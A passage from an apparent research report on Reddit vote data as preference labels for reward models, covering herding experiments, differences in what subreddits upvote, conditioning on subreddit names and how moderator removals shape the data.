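The two studies also cover different parts of the score range. Movva and colleagues compared clear winners with lower-scoring comments, and SHP had already excluded anything that scored below 2. In a full thread, many comments get no votes beyond the starting point. The two results could both be correct if formal writing helps a comment get its first votes, and slang and stories help a decent comment reach a high score.

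Differences in definition also explain some of the disagreement, especially over personal experience. "I would call a lawyer before you sign anything" contains two personal pronouns but reports no experience, whereas "Tried this last year and lost in court" reports an experience that could help the asker without using any. A pronoun count alone would make the advice seem more personal than the anecdote, although the measure also counts past-tense words, which favor the anecdote. Definitions explain less of the disagreement over tone, because a model trained to recognize formality and a feature named "uses informal or slang language" should measure similar things.

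Comment length could contribute to both results if the voting analysis did not control for it. Pronouns make up a large share of a short comment such as "I love this". Goyal and colleagues recognize this and control for length in their analysis of the tool's selections. Longer comments may also be more formal. If voters like long comments, formality would appear to help and first-person language to hurt, even if voters cared about neither.

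The choice of subreddits probably explains less than it first seems to. The questions came from 20 subreddits, but the threads came from 8,590, and only about one retrieved post in six was from the same subreddit as its question. However, almost all the threads deal with practical or personal problems. SHP also covers r/legaladvice and r/askdocs, but adds lighter subreddits such as r/asksciencefiction, where people have less reason to sound formal.

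Applying the ten language measures to the SHP-2 pairs would distinguish between these explanations. If formal answers still won, the studies would disagree because they define and measure tone differently. If informal answers won, they would disagree mainly because they compare different comments. The results from Movva and colleagues are the better guide to what a reward model learns from SHP, because they come from the same kind of pairs, but they don't show that Reddit's voters prefer informal comments in general.

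### When a story or a joke is a good answer

A preference for anecdotes sometimes reflects what the asker needs rather than the audience's taste. Goyal and colleagues point out that people go to online communities for things that official sources rarely offer, such as what a diagnosis feels like from week to week. A story is a better answer to "Has anyone recovered from this?" than a list of treatments. Someone whose dog has just died may need encouragement more than instructions. An anecdote can also be evidence, as when someone who has replaced the same part on the same car explains which bolt will stick.

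When someone asks how much of a medicine is safe to take and voters prefer a touching story about a grandmother, the story has replaced information that the asker needed. Movva and colleagues cannot separate such cases from questions that didn't call for guidance, because their method compares the answers without using the question. A finding of +10 for anecdotes instead of guidance could come mostly from questions of the second kind.

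A reward model normally reads the question as well as the answer, so it could learn to reward stories only where they fit. But it may also apply a preference to questions where it doesn't fit. In Community Alignment, answers that mentioned environmental sustainability had a win-rate change of −34, apparently because the topic was irrelevant to most of the questions, such as one about what to wear to a formal event. Movva and colleagues warn that a model might learn to penalize mentions of sustainability even when someone asks about it. Similarly, a model could learn from questions about fictional worlds that readers enjoy jokes, then joke in an answer about a rash.

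Jokes can help an asker by making a point memorable or by calming someone who is worried about nothing. But most people who vote on a joke didn't ask the question. They lose nothing if the asker's problem goes unsolved, so they can vote for whatever amused them.

When a joke is the top comment, the asker may not lose much, because they can scroll down and find the tip. A preference pair, however, treats the joke and the tip as alternatives and labels one the winner. An assistant usually gives a single reply, so if it learns to joke instead of advising, its user doesn't get the tip.

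## Randomized experiments: how displayed scores sway later voters

Comments that take an early lead often finish with high scores. The early voters may have recognized a good comment, or their votes may have attracted more votes. Vote totals can't separate these explanations, because a good comment tends to please early and late voters alike. Researchers can separate them by casting an early vote on comments they pick at random. Good and bad comments are then equally likely to get the extra vote, so if comments with and without it later differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from that vote.

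### A false first vote

In *Social influence bias*, published in *Science* in August 2013, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor report a five-month experiment on a news site similar to Reddit, which they cannot name for legal reasons. The experiment randomly gave each of 101,281 comments an upvote, a downvote or no vote when it was posted. Other users viewed the comments more than 10 million times and rated them 308,515 times, according to UPI (2013). Comments received about three ratings each on average, so one false vote could make up much of the score a reader saw.

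The first person to view a comment that had been given a false upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first person to view an untouched one. If 50 in 1,000 viewers would normally have upvoted, the false vote would raise that to 66. Final ratings were 25% higher on average, and the chance of a very high rating rose by 30%. Because comments received few ratings, the 25% gain was probably less than one point.

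False downvotes had no lasting effect on average. They led some people to vote the comment down too, but even more people responded with upvotes. Duncan Watts, a researcher on social influence quoted by MIT News, attributed these upvotes to the commenters' friends. He also asked whether the site's users were unusually positive, in which case the pattern might not hold elsewhere.

Herding also varied by topic. False upvotes attracted more upvotes in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, fun, or general news. Opinion may matter more in politics than in IT, which could explain the difference between those two topics, but it doesn't explain why business and economics differ.

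Glenski and Weninger (2016) point out in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* that the site in the experiment listed comments by time, not by score. An upvote therefore couldn't move a comment up the page, so voters must have reacted to the score itself. This makes the experiment the clearest evidence of herding, though it wasn't run on Reddit.

### Random votes on Reddit

Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015), in *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, ran their experiment on Reddit itself. Every two minutes from September 2013 to January 2014, their program took the newest post and upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone, waiting up to an hour before any vote. Four days later it recorded the post's score, and the researchers subtracted their own vote.

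Glenski and Weninger later reported a parallel experiment on comments, using the newest comment on whichever post topped Reddit's "rising" list. The table shows the changes relative to untouched posts and comments.

| | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the experiment | 93,019 | 96,486 |
| Average score after a random upvote | +11.02% | No significant change |
| Average score after a random downvote | −5.15% | −37.4% |
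| Chance of reaching 2,000 after an upvote | +24.6% | Little change |
| Chance of reaching 2,000 after a downvote | Little change | −46.6% |

A small number of popular posts accounted for most of the effect on posts. The median post finished with a score of 2 if the program upvoted it or left it alone, and a score of 1 if the program downvoted it.

Reddit sorts by votes, unlike the site in the 2013 experiment, so an added vote changes a post's position as well as its score. Glenski and Weninger think posts gained mainly because more people saw them. They suspect that downvoted comments suffered because Reddit displayed only the top 200 comments by default, and in a large thread one downvote could push a comment off that list. Reddit also has few friendships that might offset a downvote. The researchers looked for pairs of users who often replied to each other, but more than 99.9% of comments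 answered someone the commenter had never replied to before.

The Reddit experiments therefore measure herding and position together. Both are audience effects, and both can change a label.

The comment results are less reliable than the post results. Each comment had the same chance of getting an upvote, a downvote or no vote, yet the upvoted group has 35,704 comments and the untouched group has 28,952. Chance would almost never produce such a gap, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The finding that upvotes didn't help comments also depends on comparing averages. When the researchers compared the full range of scores, upvoted comments differed significantly from untouched ones, except when the vote was delayed by an hour.

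The effects on posts also varied by subreddit. Among the top 500 subreddits, upvotes had a significant effect in 22% and downvotes in 21.6%, compared with about 5% expected by chance at the usual threshold. Voters may not notice this influence. In a survey that Glenski and Weninger cite, Reddit users said other people's votes had little influence on their own.

Since 2013, Reddit moderators have been able to hide comment scores for up to a day. Tausczik and Cupani (2020), in *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit*, compared 68 matched programming and data-science subreddits, some of which hid scores. They expected hidden scores to draw attention away from early comments, but found little or no evidence of it. This is weak evidence against herding, because moderators chose whether to hide scores and the researchers judged attention from how discussions developed rather than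 from votes.

### A test on Stack Overflow finds no herding

For *Good Question!* (2026), Wachs, Röseler and colleagues gave one or two upvotes to randomly chosen new questions on Stack Overflow between June and October 2022. They analyzed 22,856 questions. Four weeks later, the upvoted questions had about 12 more views than the others, which averaged 75. About 65% of the upvoted questions had gained an answer, compared with 56% of the others. But the estimated change in votes from other users was −0.009, which is indistinguishable from zero.

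This result does not clearly contradict the 2013 one, because Stack Overflow users cast few votes on the questions. The scores of questions that the experimenters left alone rose by only 0.07 on average in four weeks. A 25% increase on that would be less than 0.02 votes, about the smallest effect the experiment could have ruled out. Wachs and colleagues also report that the upvoted questions' total scores were only about 0.2 higher than the others' after four weeks, which is hard to reconcile with the one or two votes each had received. The experiment makes a large herding effect on questions unlikely, but it provides little evidence about answers, which SHP-2 compares.

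Jiang (2025), in *Encouraging Online Knowledge Contributions*, upvoted answers at random in an experiment with 12,182 Stack Overflow users and studied what the answerers did next. One anonymous upvote made them about 15% more likely to post another answer. Over the next three weeks, they were also 7.3% more likely to cast an upvote and about 20% more likely to cast a downvote. An early vote can therefore affect who votes later, even if the displayed score sways no one.

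### Two equally good comments

Suppose two people give equally good advice about a soggy pie crust. Both comments start with a score of 1, 4 in every 100 readers would normally upvote each one, and nobody downvotes. Then someone accidentally upvotes one of them. Readers now upvote the leading comment 25% more often, so it gets 5 upvotes per 100 readers instead of 4. The 25% comes from the 2013 experiment, and the other numbers are invented.

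| Readers so far | Unlucky comment | Lucky comment, if herding continues | Lucky comment, if herding stops after 100 readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 500 | 21 | 27 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 41 | 52 | 43 |

The lucky comment is labeled the winner whether it leads by 2 points or 11. Developers can avoid many such labels by keeping only pairs in which one score is much higher than the other. Movva and colleagues required the winner to have at least twice the loser's score, which would have excluded this pair in both cases.

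If the unlucky comment is instead slightly better, and 4.4 in every 100 readers upvote it, it has 45 points after 1,000 readers. If herding continues, it still trails the lucky comment, 52 to 45. If herding stops after 100 readers, it catches up at 500 readers and leads 45 to 43 at 1,000. So a large crowd can correct early luck only if herding fades.

The experiments don't establish how long herding lasts. The comments in the 2013 experiment got too few votes to show what happens after hundreds of votes. On Reddit, randomly upvoted posts were more likely to reach 2,000 points, so early votes can have a lasting effect, but the cause may be better placement on the page rather than herding.

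### What SHP's timing rule fixes

In SHP, the preferred comment is always the later of the two, so it can't have scored higher just by having more time to collect votes. This rule also guards against herding caused by a head start. The earlier comment often already has a higher score when the later one appears, so herding would usually help the earlier one.

But the rule doesn't correct for a later comment's early luck. SHP would leave the pair out if the lucky pie-crust comment came first, but would record that comment as preferred if it came second. When luck is equally likely to favor either comment, the rule removes only about half of these accidental wins.

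A later comment has had less time to collect votes, so if it is no better than an earlier one, it usually needs luck to outscore it. Among evenly matched comments, SHP may therefore tend to select pairs in which the later one was lucky.

An early downvote on the first comment can also make the second comment win. If the downvote is the first vote, it lowers the comment's score from 1 to 0, and the comment then needs at least two more upvotes than downvotes among later votes to enter SHP.

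Researchers have tried to correct votes for these effects. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) describes a method meant to estimate quality by removing both position and herding effects together. An earlier method the paper discusses corrects for herding using the order in which votes arrived. Developers can't apply that correction to SHP because it records only final scores.

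### Changed opinions or changed clicks

People might follow a score because they take it as evidence of quality. Someone who knows nothing about contract law, for example, may assume that an answer with 200 upvotes is sound. People might also follow a score because they don't want to disagree with the crowd, a tendency the psychologist Solomon Asch demonstrated in the 1950s. If the first explanation is right, people who can judge quality for themselves should herd less. *Culling the herd* (2016), a randomized experiment with "likes" on a video-on-demand service, tentatively supports this. Viewers there had other information about the films, which may have made their ratings less prone to herding. If this explanation holds, herding should be stronger in r/legaladvice than among experienced cooks in r/askculinary.

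Taylor (2013), in a *Science* paper on social influence bias, also considers whether a false upvote merely attracts voters who like to upvote. The researchers followed the same users over time and found little evidence of this. Instead, the share of upvotes changed within the same groups of users. Taylor calls this opinion change, but the experiment recorded only votes, and a person might upvote a popular comment without thinking any better of it.

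In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) randomized the comments, rather than scores, displayed under a racial justice organization's Facebook posts, which reached about one million Americans. Opposing comments raised reactions, comments and link clicks by 15% to 43%, while supportive ones had little effect. In a separate survey experiment, similar opposing comments made people's attitudes less progressive and reduced their donations to the organization. Comments from other users can therefore change opinions, but scores may not have the same effect because, unlike these comments, they contain no arguments.

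### Random errors or a tilt toward one taste

Herding adds only noise to the labels if early votes are unrelated to how a comment is written. The researchers assigned their votes at random, but ordinary first votes reflect the tastes of the people who cast them.

Suppose readers as a whole like jokes and plain tips equally, but when a joke competes with a tip, the joke gets the first upvote 60% of the time, and whichever comment gets the first upvote finishes ahead 80% of the time. The joke then wins in 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of pairs. A reward model fitted to the results of these pairs would give jokes a bonus of ln(0.56 / 0.44), about 0.24, even though readers as a whole don't prefer them. If each were equally likely to get the first upvote, the joke would win half the time and get no bonus.

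Herding could therefore amplify the taste of whoever votes first. If first voters resemble the rest of the crowd, the majority's favorite style would win more often than its popularity warrants. If they are mostly heavy users, who cast 86% of the votes in the Cura sample, everyone else's votes would tend to reinforce theirs.

None of these studies reports whether a false upvote helps some styles of comment more than others. Researchers could find out by randomly upvoting jokes and plain tips in the same threads and comparing how much each gains. They would also need to know which styles attract the first real votes, and final scores don't record that.

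## Comparisons between subreddits: what each community upvotes

Averages across Reddit hide differences between its communities. Researchers look for these differences by training a model to predict scores in each subreddit, then checking which traits raise its predictions or how the predictions change when they swap one subreddit for another. Such a predictor is close to a reward model for a single community, so these studies also suggest what developers would get by training on that community's votes alone.

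### Changing one trait at a time

In *VALUESCOPE*, Park, Li and colleagues (2024) studied 13 subreddits on gender, politics, science and finance. They trained a model for each subreddit to predict a comment's score from its text, the post's title and the time. Given two real comments, the models picked the higher-scoring one 73.9% of the time on average.

Real comments alone would reveal little about a trait such as sarcasm, because r/askscience is mostly serious and its parody, r/shittyaskscience, is mostly sarcastic. The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite each comment in five versions, for example from very toxic to very supportive, while keeping its content, and compared the predicted scores. In their example, changing "ty!" to "thank you" raises the prediction from 2 to 5, and they attribute the 3-point increase to formality.

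In the politics subreddits, formal and neutral comments had similar predicted scores, but the predictions fell steeply as comments became more casual. All 13 communities favored supportive comments over toxic ones, but to different degrees. Among the science subreddits, r/askscience and r/asksciencediscussion rewarded supportive comments more than r/shittyaskscience did.

However, nobody voted on the rewritten comments. People familiar with the topics judged 71.3% of the rewrites suitable for the subreddit, compared with 91.0% of the originals. If the language model writes formal comments better than casual ones, casual comments would seem less popular than they are.

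### Humor nearly everywhere, politeness less often

*Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (Goyal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) sampled 16,000 comments from 80 subreddits, half from 2016 and half from 2022, all in the top 5% of scores for their subreddit. The language model GPT-4o then named up to three traits that might explain each comment's high score.

Humor appeared in all 80 subreddits in 2016 and in all but r/legaladvice in 2022. GPT-4o found it in about half of the 2016 comments and a third of the 2022 ones. But 49 of the 72 trait categories for 2022 appeared in fewer than a quarter of the subreddits.

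Funny comments therefore reach the top almost everywhere, but humor may not be the reason. The researchers looked for these traits only in high-scoring comments, and low-scoring ones may have contained just as many jokes.

Researchers compared high-scoring and low-scoring comments on supportiveness, agreement and politeness, using software to rate each trait and combining the ratings into one number. In 2016, comments with higher combined ratings were less likely to score highly in 45 of the 59 subreddits with a statistically significant result. In 2022, the same was true in 41 of 50. Exceptions included r/aww and r/science in 2016, where comments with higher combined ratings did much better.

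The combined measure also missed most of what communities upvoted. For 50 of the 64 categories in 2016 and 62 of the 72 in 2022, it flagged fewer than a quarter of the comments that GPT-4o had put in the category. These low shares are less surprising given that the measure flagged only comments rated at least one standard deviation above average, which would be about 16% of all comments if the ratings follow a bell curve.

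These results seem to conflict with Park and colleagues' finding that every subreddit favors support over toxicity, but the studies made different comparisons. Park's team compared versions of the same comment in different tones, and used only direct replies to posts. Goyal, Lambert and colleagues compared different comments, including replies deep in a thread, which get few votes. A blunt correction might also outscore a polite remark because it contains more information, so voters could prefer a kinder version of any given comment and still upvote many unkind ones.

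### Long answers, sarcasm and the word "I"

In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) examined 19 traits in 45 subreddits. Nine were stylistic, such as verbosity and sarcasm, and ten were values, such as tradition and security. Their model learned how much weight to give each trait when predicting which of two comments scored higher. Verbosity had its greatest weight in r/AskHistorians, and sarcasm had its greatest in r/MaliciousCompliance, where people tell stories about following foolish orders to the letter.

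A large weight means that a trait helps with prediction, which could be because voters like it or dislike it. The researchers checked this in r/AskHistorians and found that longer comments tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.12, so length accounted for about 1.4% of the variation. They did not report a similar check for sarcasm in r/MaliciousCompliance.

The traits also added little to the model's accuracy.

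| What the model used | Correct picks, average of 45 subreddits |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without training on votes | 57.9% |
| Text of the post and comment | 80.9% |
| Text and posting time | 83.7% |
| Text, posting time and the 19 traits | 84.9% |

Adding the posting time improved accuracy by 2.8 points, while adding the 19 traits improved it by only 1.2. Voters may care about the traits more than this suggests, because a model can learn to recognize sarcasm from the text alone.

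*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) found that the same trait can help a comment in one kind of subreddit and hurt it in another. The study used 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits, half from the top 5% of scores in each subreddit and half from the bottom 70%. Words such as "I" and "my" raised a comment's predicted approval in advice subreddits and lowered it in science ones, while questions had the opposite effect. Supportive and polite language also helped in advice subreddits but hurt in those on gaming, science and politics.

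The finding about "I" appears to contradict the audit of Reddit Answers, in which voters disfavored personal language in threads that were mostly about practical and personal problems. The audit compared comments within each thread, whereas VASTU compared comments across threads. Threads full of personal stories may attract more voters, which would raise the scores of personal comments in VASTU but not their ranking within a thread.

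### Can a model recognize what a community likes?

VASTU also tested how well different models can tell the high-scoring comments from the rest, again on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, shown the subreddit's description and the comment being answered | 0.62 |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small model trained on votes and shown the same context | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT, trained on all 15 subreddits together | 0.73 |
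| ModernBERT, trained separately on each subreddit | 0.74 |

With the simplest prompts, models not trained on the votes missed more than 80% of the comments that communities valued. GPT-4o's mistakes often came from rejecting short, witty or profane comments as low effort. It also overrated some comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong. The only models tested without this training were GPT-4o, its smaller version and GPT-5-mini. Newer models have overtaken all three and might do better.

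Training a separate model for each subreddit gave ModernBERT an advantage of only 0.01, while a simpler model improved from 0.65 to 0.69. Goyal, Zhan and colleagues see this advantage as evidence against using one model of quality for every community. The separate models did slightly better even though each learned from only about a fifteenth of the data, which suggests that each subreddit's votes contain some local information. But most of what the models learned seems to apply across all 15 subreddits.

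### Taste, topic or traffic

A model that predicts comment scores can be accurate without having learned anything about voters' taste. When a popular game comes out, comments about it may score highly because more people are reading. The model would then learn to predict higher scores for comments that mention the game, even though voters don't particularly like them.

PrefPalette trained models on comments from 2022 and tested them on comments from January 2023. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 69.3%, and the accuracy of the model that used only text fell to 56.2%, not far above guessing. A community's taste is unlikely to change that much in a month, so the models had probably learned a good deal about 2022's topics and threads. Another possible reason for the drop is that some of the January comments were too new to have settled scores, because the researchers used a copy of Reddit collected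 that month.

In *Characterizing the Language of Online Communities and its Relation to Community Reception*, Tran and Ostendorf (2016) tried to separate topic from style. They used threads with at least 100 comments, drawn from eight subreddits. To measure style, they kept about 850 common words and replaced the rest with their parts of speech, such as "noun". To measure topic, they grouped words that tend to occur together. The style model identified a thread's subreddit 86.5% of the time, compared with 71.1% for the best topic model.

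Threads that matched their subreddit's usual style had higher scores in all eight communities, with correlations from 0.13 in r/fitness to 0.53 in r/politics. Matching the subreddit's usual topics never had a significant positive correlation with scores, and in several subreddits the correlation was negative. Subreddits therefore seem to reward a way of writing as well as a subject. The measure of style still picks up some topic, since its 850 words include some, such as "planet" and "muscles", that reveal what a thread is about. The scores were also for whole threads, not competing answers.

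Comparing votes on the same content in different subreddits controls for topic. *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018), a survey of research on the site, describes how Lakkaraju, McAuley and Leskovec did this with pictures that users had submitted more than once. They compared each score with the community's average, so that a busy subreddit would not seem more enthusiastic just because it had more voters. They also allowed for people who had already seen the picture elsewhere.

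None of the comment studies above followed real answers in this way, so some of the differences they found may come from what people ask in each subreddit or how many people are there to vote.

### Pooling two subreddits

Suppose someone asks "Why is the sky blue?" in both r/askscience and r/shittyaskscience, and the same three answers appear in each. One explains how air scatters blue light. Another says the sky is sad. The third gives the explanation and adds the joke. The percentages below are invented, but they fit Park and colleagues' finding that r/askscience prefers serious comments.

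| Comparison | r/askscience | r/shittyaskscience | Equal numbers of pairs from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation beats joke | 93% | 7% | 50% |
| Explanation with joke beats explanation | 40% | 90% | 65% |
| Explanation with joke beats joke | 90% | 40% | 65% |

A reward model trained only on r/askscience would score the plain explanation highest, and one trained only on r/shittyaskscience would score the joke highest. A model trained on both, without subreddit labels on the pairs, would score the explanation with the joke highest, above each of the other two answers by ln(0.65 / 0.35), about 0.62. The assistant would then learn to add the joke for everyone, although neither community likes that answer best.

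*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when the data omits something that shaped the labels, such as the name of the subreddit, a reward model ranks answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count is how often it would beat the alternatives on average. In the example, the explanation with the joke wins 65% of its comparisons, and the other two answers each win 42.5%.

The result also depends on how much of the data comes from each subreddit. With these numbers, the plain explanation ranks first only if at least five of every six pairs come from r/askscience.

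A reward model also receives the question as input, and the question often indicates which subreddit it came from. For example, a question about why the moon hasn't melted if it's made of cheese probably wasn't posted in r/askscience. The model could then learn to reward jokes only in answers to that kind of question. Pooling data across subreddits therefore causes the most trouble when communities with different tastes receive similar questions.

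### Telling the model which subreddit voted

One remedy is to put the subreddit's name in front of each question in the training data, as Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) did in *COMPO*. They collected more than a million preference pairs from 187 subreddits, using the same timing rule as SHP but choosing communities whose tastes were likely to differ.

They first trained reward models with and without the names. They then trained assistants with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts an assistant using the pairs directly, without a separate reward model. GPT-4 judged which of two assistants' answers would get more upvotes in the subreddit.

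| Subject | Reward model accuracy, without and with the name | Assistant with the name beats assistant without it | Wrong name beats right name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 65.7%, 66.0% | 56.7% | 47.8% |
| Science | 66.1%, 66.2% | 55.6% | 44.2% |
| History | 64.1%, 65.2% | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Politics | 63.4%, 64.2% | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3%, 64.5% | 55.0% | 46.1% |

Giving the reward models the subreddit's name improved them by only 0.1 to 1.2 points. The name helped the assistants more clearly, and giving them a random subreddit's name made their answers worse in every subject. As expected, the name helped less when the question already revealed the subreddit.

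GPT-4's judgments are doubtful here because the later GPT-4o was poor at recognizing popular comments in VASTU. GPT-4 might also favor a stereotype of what r/Conservative likes over what its members upvote. Kumar and colleagues therefore also asked people to judge answers for eight subreddits. They preferred the assistant with the subreddit's name 46.5% of the time and the one without it 37.1%, and called the rest ties. The difference was largest in r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%. Results were mixed for history, where GPT-4's judgments had shown the biggest improvement.

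The human judgments also have weaknesses. Only 58% of the judges used the subreddit at least occasionally, and the others prepared by browsing it for 5 to 10 minutes. Judges marked 14.2% of the answers from the assistant given the subreddit's name as gibberish or repetitive, compared with 18.8% from the other assistant. Some of the first assistant's advantage may therefore come from more coherent writing.

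### One standard or many

Researchers who favor conditioning (telling the model whose preferences to follow) argue that following average preferences can leave many groups dissatisfied. Kumar and colleagues add that language models already tend to sound liberal and to reflect men's voices. They say the large improvements in r/Conservative and r/AskWomen suggest that conditioning can help groups that an average represents poorly. Goyal, Zhan and colleagues propose giving each community its own small add-on to a shared model.

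One argument for a general standard is that someone who asks an assistant about a rash hasn't chosen a subreddit, so the developer would have to choose one for them. Some preferences also seem to be widely shared. *The Language of Approval* (Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, 2025) analyzed 11 million posts from 100 subreddits, holding constant the author's record, the timing and the community. An increase of one standard deviation in readability raised the odds of a high score by about 40%, while toxicity lowered them by about 5%. These estimates assume that nothing unmeasured affected both the wording and the score, and they concern posts, not answers.

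Goyal, Lambert and colleagues suggest that moderators could use the most widely shared values as "sensible defaults" for their communities. But the most widely shared value in their study was humor. An assistant built on whatever nearly every subreddit upvotes might be readable and civil, but it might also joke when someone asks about a rash. Developers would need some measure of helpfulness other than votes to keep the readability and drop the jokes.

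The most serious objection to conditioning is that a community's taste can include its prejudices. *Discovering and Categorising Language Biases in Reddit* (2020) presents a method for finding biases about gender and other protected characteristics in particular subreddits, and notes that these may differ from the biases of society at large. Models can absorb such biases. *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models* (2023) uses this by fine-tuning a language model on text from six communities so that its output will reveal their stereotypes.

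A model trained on one subreddit's votes could likewise learn to reward insults that the subreddit's members enjoy. Of the 16,000 popular comments that Goyal, Lambert and colleagues studied, GPT-4o labeled 135 as undeserving of their votes, and 58 of those contained offensive or derogatory language. That is a tiny share, but the sample came from popular, mostly mainstream subreddits. Li and colleagues warn that upvotes may show what is popular locally rather than what is desirable, and that modeling them closely could reinforce echo chambers.

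Pooling votes across subreddits mixes a community's prejudices with everyone else's preferences, which weakens the prejudices but makes them harder to trace. If the model is instead conditioned on each subreddit's name, a developer can test how it behaves under each name and refuse to use some of the names.

But labeling votes by subreddit also treats a community's members as if they agreed, so the preferences of those who are usually outvoted disappear from the data, just as small communities' preferences do when subreddits are pooled. The label can also become outdated as membership changes. In 2021, some members of r/wallstreetbets left to start r/wallstreetbetsnew, and Park and colleagues found that the original community then became less supportive and more fond of humor. A model trained on its earlier votes would partly reflect the tastes of people who had left.

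The choice matters most in subjects such as politics and gender, where groups with opposing views receive similar questions and where a community's prejudices could do the most harm. Kumar and colleagues recommend combining conditioning with answers that present several viewpoints and with controls that users can understand, but they did not build or test such a system.

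## Removal records: what moderators take out of the vote data

Votes show what a community likes only among the comments its moderators leave up. Removing a comment ends the voting on it and erases its text, author and score from Reddit's public data, leaving only an ID number, so the comment can't be used in a preference pair.

A removed comment may still have affected the scores of other comments. About 40% of moderator removals in r/changemyview took more than two hours. In that time, a comment can draw votes and attention away from other comments.

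### Eight norms that most communities share

To find out what moderators remove, researchers have to save comments before they disappear. Chandrasekharan and Gilbert (2019), in *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit*, describe a program that copied comments as people posted them, from May 2016 to March 2017, and checked a day later which ones were gone. They excluded more than a million replies to removed comments, because removing a comment sometimes also removes the whole discussion below it. That left 2,831,664 removed comments from 100 subreddits.

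They trained a separate model on each subreddit's removals, then asked all 100 models whether they would remove each comment. When at least 85 agreed, the researchers treated the comment as breaking a norm shared across Reddit. They sorted these comments by topic and identified eight kinds:

- misogynistic slurs
- racist or homophobic hate speech
- personal attacks
- name-calling, or claiming that someone is too sensitive
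- links to pornography
- attacks on Reddit or on particular subreddits
- abuse and criticism of moderators
- opposing political views about Donald Trump

The last item covers criticism of Trump in some subreddits and support for him in others. Chandrasekharan and Gilbert think moderators remove these comments because they derail discussions. Removing them can make a subreddit's members look more united in the surviving comments than they are.

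However, the models predicted whether each of 100 communities would remove a comment posted in only one of them. A model that associated Trump's name with removals might flag comments from both his supporters and his critics. So the eight norms are better evidence of which subjects get comments removed than of which opinions do.

Criticism of moderators also makes up very little of what they remove. *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (2024) reports that the average community in its sample removed 102 posts or comments that didn't mention the moderators for every one that did.

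### Most violations stay up

In *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) estimated what share of violations of these norms moderators remove. They used 97 of the same subreddits, since the other three had closed. Models flagged suspicious comments, and trained workers checked a sample of them. By the researchers' estimate, moderators removed 4.86% of violations in 2016–17 and 10.54% in December 2020.

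Moderators caught some kinds far more often than others.

| Violation | Share removed, 2016–17 |
|---|---|
| Links to pornography | 34.5% |
| Abuse or criticism of moderators | 26.2% |
| Claiming that someone is too sensitive | 12.9% |
| Inflammatory political claims | 4.3% |
| Misogynistic or vulgar slurs | 4.1% |

Software can recognize a pornographic link from its address, but it may need context to recognize an insult. Personal attacks made up almost half of the violations that stayed up in 2016–17 and 62% in 2020. The political category is broader than the one about Trump, so its 4.3% doesn't show how often moderators removed opposing views about him.

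Voters partly make up for what moderators miss by scoring it lower. Violations that moderators missed had an average score of 7.3 in 2016–17, compared with 10.3 for all comments, and 6.1 in 2020, compared with 12.2. A few popular comments can raise an average a lot, but some violations clearly scored well above SHP's minimum of 2. An insulting answer can therefore enter the training data and even be labeled the preferred answer.

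The two studies together also suggest that most removals have little to do with the eight norms. About 16 million violations stayed up in 2016–17. If moderators removed 4.86% of all violations, they removed about 0.8 million. Chandrasekharan and Gilbert counted 2.8 million removed comments in nearly the same subreddits, so more than two thirds of the removals would have had other causes, probably local rules in many cases. The share with other causes may be lower, because the workers judged comments without seeing the conversation and could have missed some violations.

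### Moderators overrule their own bots

In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied how often moderators disagree, using five years of records from 24 subreddits that publish their moderation logs. The records contain 4.3 million decisions to remove or approve content. About one case in seven was disputed, meaning that two moderators, human or automated, made opposite decisions about it.

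In 87% of the disputed sequences classified, a bot acted first and a human made the final decision. Usually the bot had removed a comment and a human restored it. One bot removed a comment containing "europoor", a joking word for a poor European, because its racism filter matched the word. Another removed a comment containing "entrenched" because the letters "tren" were on a list meant to block discussion of transgender topics. When two humans disagreed, the one who reversed the decision had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average.

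These figures include only the mistakes that another moderator noticed and reversed. In the political subreddits, filters removed comments for words such as "idiot", even when commenters were describing themselves, and human moderators rarely intervened. A low dispute rate can mean that the removals were right or that nobody checked them. The sample also consists mainly of political and controversial communities that volunteered their logs, so r/askbaking may have very different rates.

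A comment that is hidden and later restored has still missed the votes it would have received in between. Suppose a filter hides a good answer during a thread's busiest three hours. A later answer overtakes it, and SHP records the later one as preferred. SHP's timing rule assumes that the earlier comment had more time to collect votes, but here it had less. Neither the scores nor the posting times show that the earlier answer was hidden.

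Only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments in the logs had a removal reason that the researchers could interpret. Alipour and colleagues also gave six language models the subreddit's rules and the comment, and asked whether to remove it. On a measure where guessing would score about 0.5, the best model, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on undisputed human decisions and about 0.51 when humans had disagreed. Newer models might do better, but some decisions depend on a user's history or intentions, which may not be clear from the comment's text.

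### What authors do after a removal

Removals can also change which answers people write later. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) studied this in r/changemyview, which supplies about a tenth of SHP. Its moderators remove comments that are hostile, don't challenge the original post, or lack substance, such as pure jokes and bare links.

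The researchers compared an author's last comment before a removal with the first one after it. They then compared that change with the change over the same period in a similar author whose rule-breaking comment moderators had not yet removed. They needed this second comparison because someone who posts an angry comment may calm down without a moderator's help.

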